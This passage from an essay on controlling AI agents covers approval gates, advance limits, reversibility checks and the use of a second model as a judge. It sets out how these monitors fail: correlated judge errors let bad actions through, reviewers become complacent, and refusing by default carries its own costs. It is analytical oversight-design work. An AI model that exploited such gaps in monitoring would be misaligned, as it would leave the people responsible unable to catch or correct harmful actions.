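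*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies advance limits to computer security, where an attack can move faster than any approval. An accountable person decides beforehand which actions the software may take without waiting for approval. These must be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. All other actions need approval, and the software can't take them when there is no time to get it. Ghanem also weighs how serious the consequences are, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent tool can check the result and whether an attacker might be manipulating the system.

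A company could combine these designs along the following lines:

| Kind of action | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a record | Runs freely |
| People can undo it quickly | Moving a file to a recycle bin | Runs at once, with an audit afterwards |
| Depends on the circumstances | Pressing an unfamiliar button | Goes to a second check or a person |
| Nobody can undo it | Erasing the last copy of a file | Needs a named person's approval, or isn't available |

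The last row contains two very different controls. Approval depends on a person noticing a problem, while removing the option sets a limit, like the infusion pump's maximum dose. That limit can also block legitimate work. For example, an agent that can't erase files can't help a company delete a customer's data when she requests it.

### Reversibility is also a prediction

*Revisable by Design* claims that an agent's tools determine how reversible a task is, so developers know this before the work begins. That seems too confident, because whether people can undo an action often depends on the state of the world when the agent takes it. Many storage systems keep old versions of every file, so an overwritten file can be restored. Switching off version history can also be undone, since anyone can switch it back on. But if an agent switches off version history and then overwrites a file, the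 old contents are lost, even though a check might have labelled each action reversible.

In *Beyond Remediation*, Duseja (2026) calls harm effectively irreversible if people can't restore something functionally equivalent within the period that matters to those governing the system. If a hospital needs two weeks to restore its medication records, the data is recoverable, but some patients will need it on the first day.

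A check that sorts actions by reversibility has an error rate, like any other classifier. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 100 of them are irreversible. A check that catches 99% of those misses one a day. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other actions, a person receives 297 requests a day, a third of them for irreversible actions. The irreversible action missed each day will usually do no harm, because most irreversible actions are also correct, but the company is again relying on an action being likely to be correct.

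Using a second model as the judge may help less than its error rate suggests. Ghanem adapts the old result from software reliability that two checkers fail together more often than their separate error rates imply if the same cases are hard for both. In an example where 100 of 1,000 actions are hard, the agent gets half of the hard ones wrong and the judge misses half of those errors. On the easy ones, both rates are 5%. Each then has an overall failure rate of 9.5%, so if their failures were unrelated, about 9 bad actions in 1,000 would get through. Because the same actions are hard for both, about 27 do. Ghanem cites research in which different models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

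The best answer to these difficulties is to make actions reversible instead of predicting whether they will be. If the storage system keeps every deleted file for thirty days, and the agent's account cannot change that setting, nobody has to guess whether a deletion is recoverable. Replit made a change of this kind when it separated development data from live data. The method works well for files and databases, and for payments if the bank holds them for a day. It works badly for medicine and driving, where injuries often cannot be undone.

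### Delay, habit and the cost of doing nothing

At one minute each, checking the 297 requests in the example would take someone about five hours a day. A check can also take longer than the decision allows. Ghanem argues that when software repairs a flaw in seconds, a person's approval becomes a bottleneck that the organisation will eventually remove. He also gives reasons to think that removing the approval step is sometimes right. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, programs that weren't allowed human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and discovered 18 unknown ones in real software. Requiring approval at each step would have slowed that work, most of which did no harm beyond what people could repair.

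People who do have time to check may stop checking. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that both experts and beginners become complacent when they oversee automation that is usually right, and that training doesn't fix this. If 296 of the day's 297 requests are fine, the person will learn to press "approve", and the remaining request looks the same as the others. In that research, people became vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied, so an organisation could plant errors among the requests and count how many its reviewers catch. It would then at least know how reliable their approval is. Ghanem also recommends that reviewers give their own judgement first, as the neurosurgeons did in the glioma experiment. Duseja proposes adding deliberate friction to the user's screen. Either would make each request slower to answer, so the check would have to send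 fewer.

The most serious difficulty for this position is that its safe option is usually to do nothing. That is a good default for an agent that files invoices or manages accounts, because waiting does little harm. Elsewhere, waiting can do irreversible harm. If a computer is sending stolen data to an attacker, the data is gone for good by the time a manager answers the phone. If a doctor withholds antibiotics from a patient with sepsis until every condition on a list is met, the patient may die. A car in traffic has no neutral action, which is why Cruise's cars had a rule for pulling over. Li and Zhao make the general point that "Refusing is not safe", although they are thinking mainly of users whose tasks go undone.

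Ghanem's answer covers the stolen data, because disconnecting a computer is reversible and an accountable person can therefore authorise the software to do it without asking. The same reasoning works in medicine when one option is easier to reverse than the other. Doctors who admit a patient unnecessarily can send her home the next day, but they may not be able to save a patient they should have admitted. A hospital could therefore let a pneumonia model recommend admission freely but require a doctor's independent judgement before anyone goes home. That rule would have protected the patients with asthma even if nobody had inspected the model.

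The project set out to treat low-risk patients at home, but the rule would have sent every one of those decisions back to a doctor. In a full hospital, giving a bed to one patient means another goes without. To choose where to set the limit, the hospital would have to estimate how many patients each policy harms, and for that it needs accurate predictions and, preferably, a trial.
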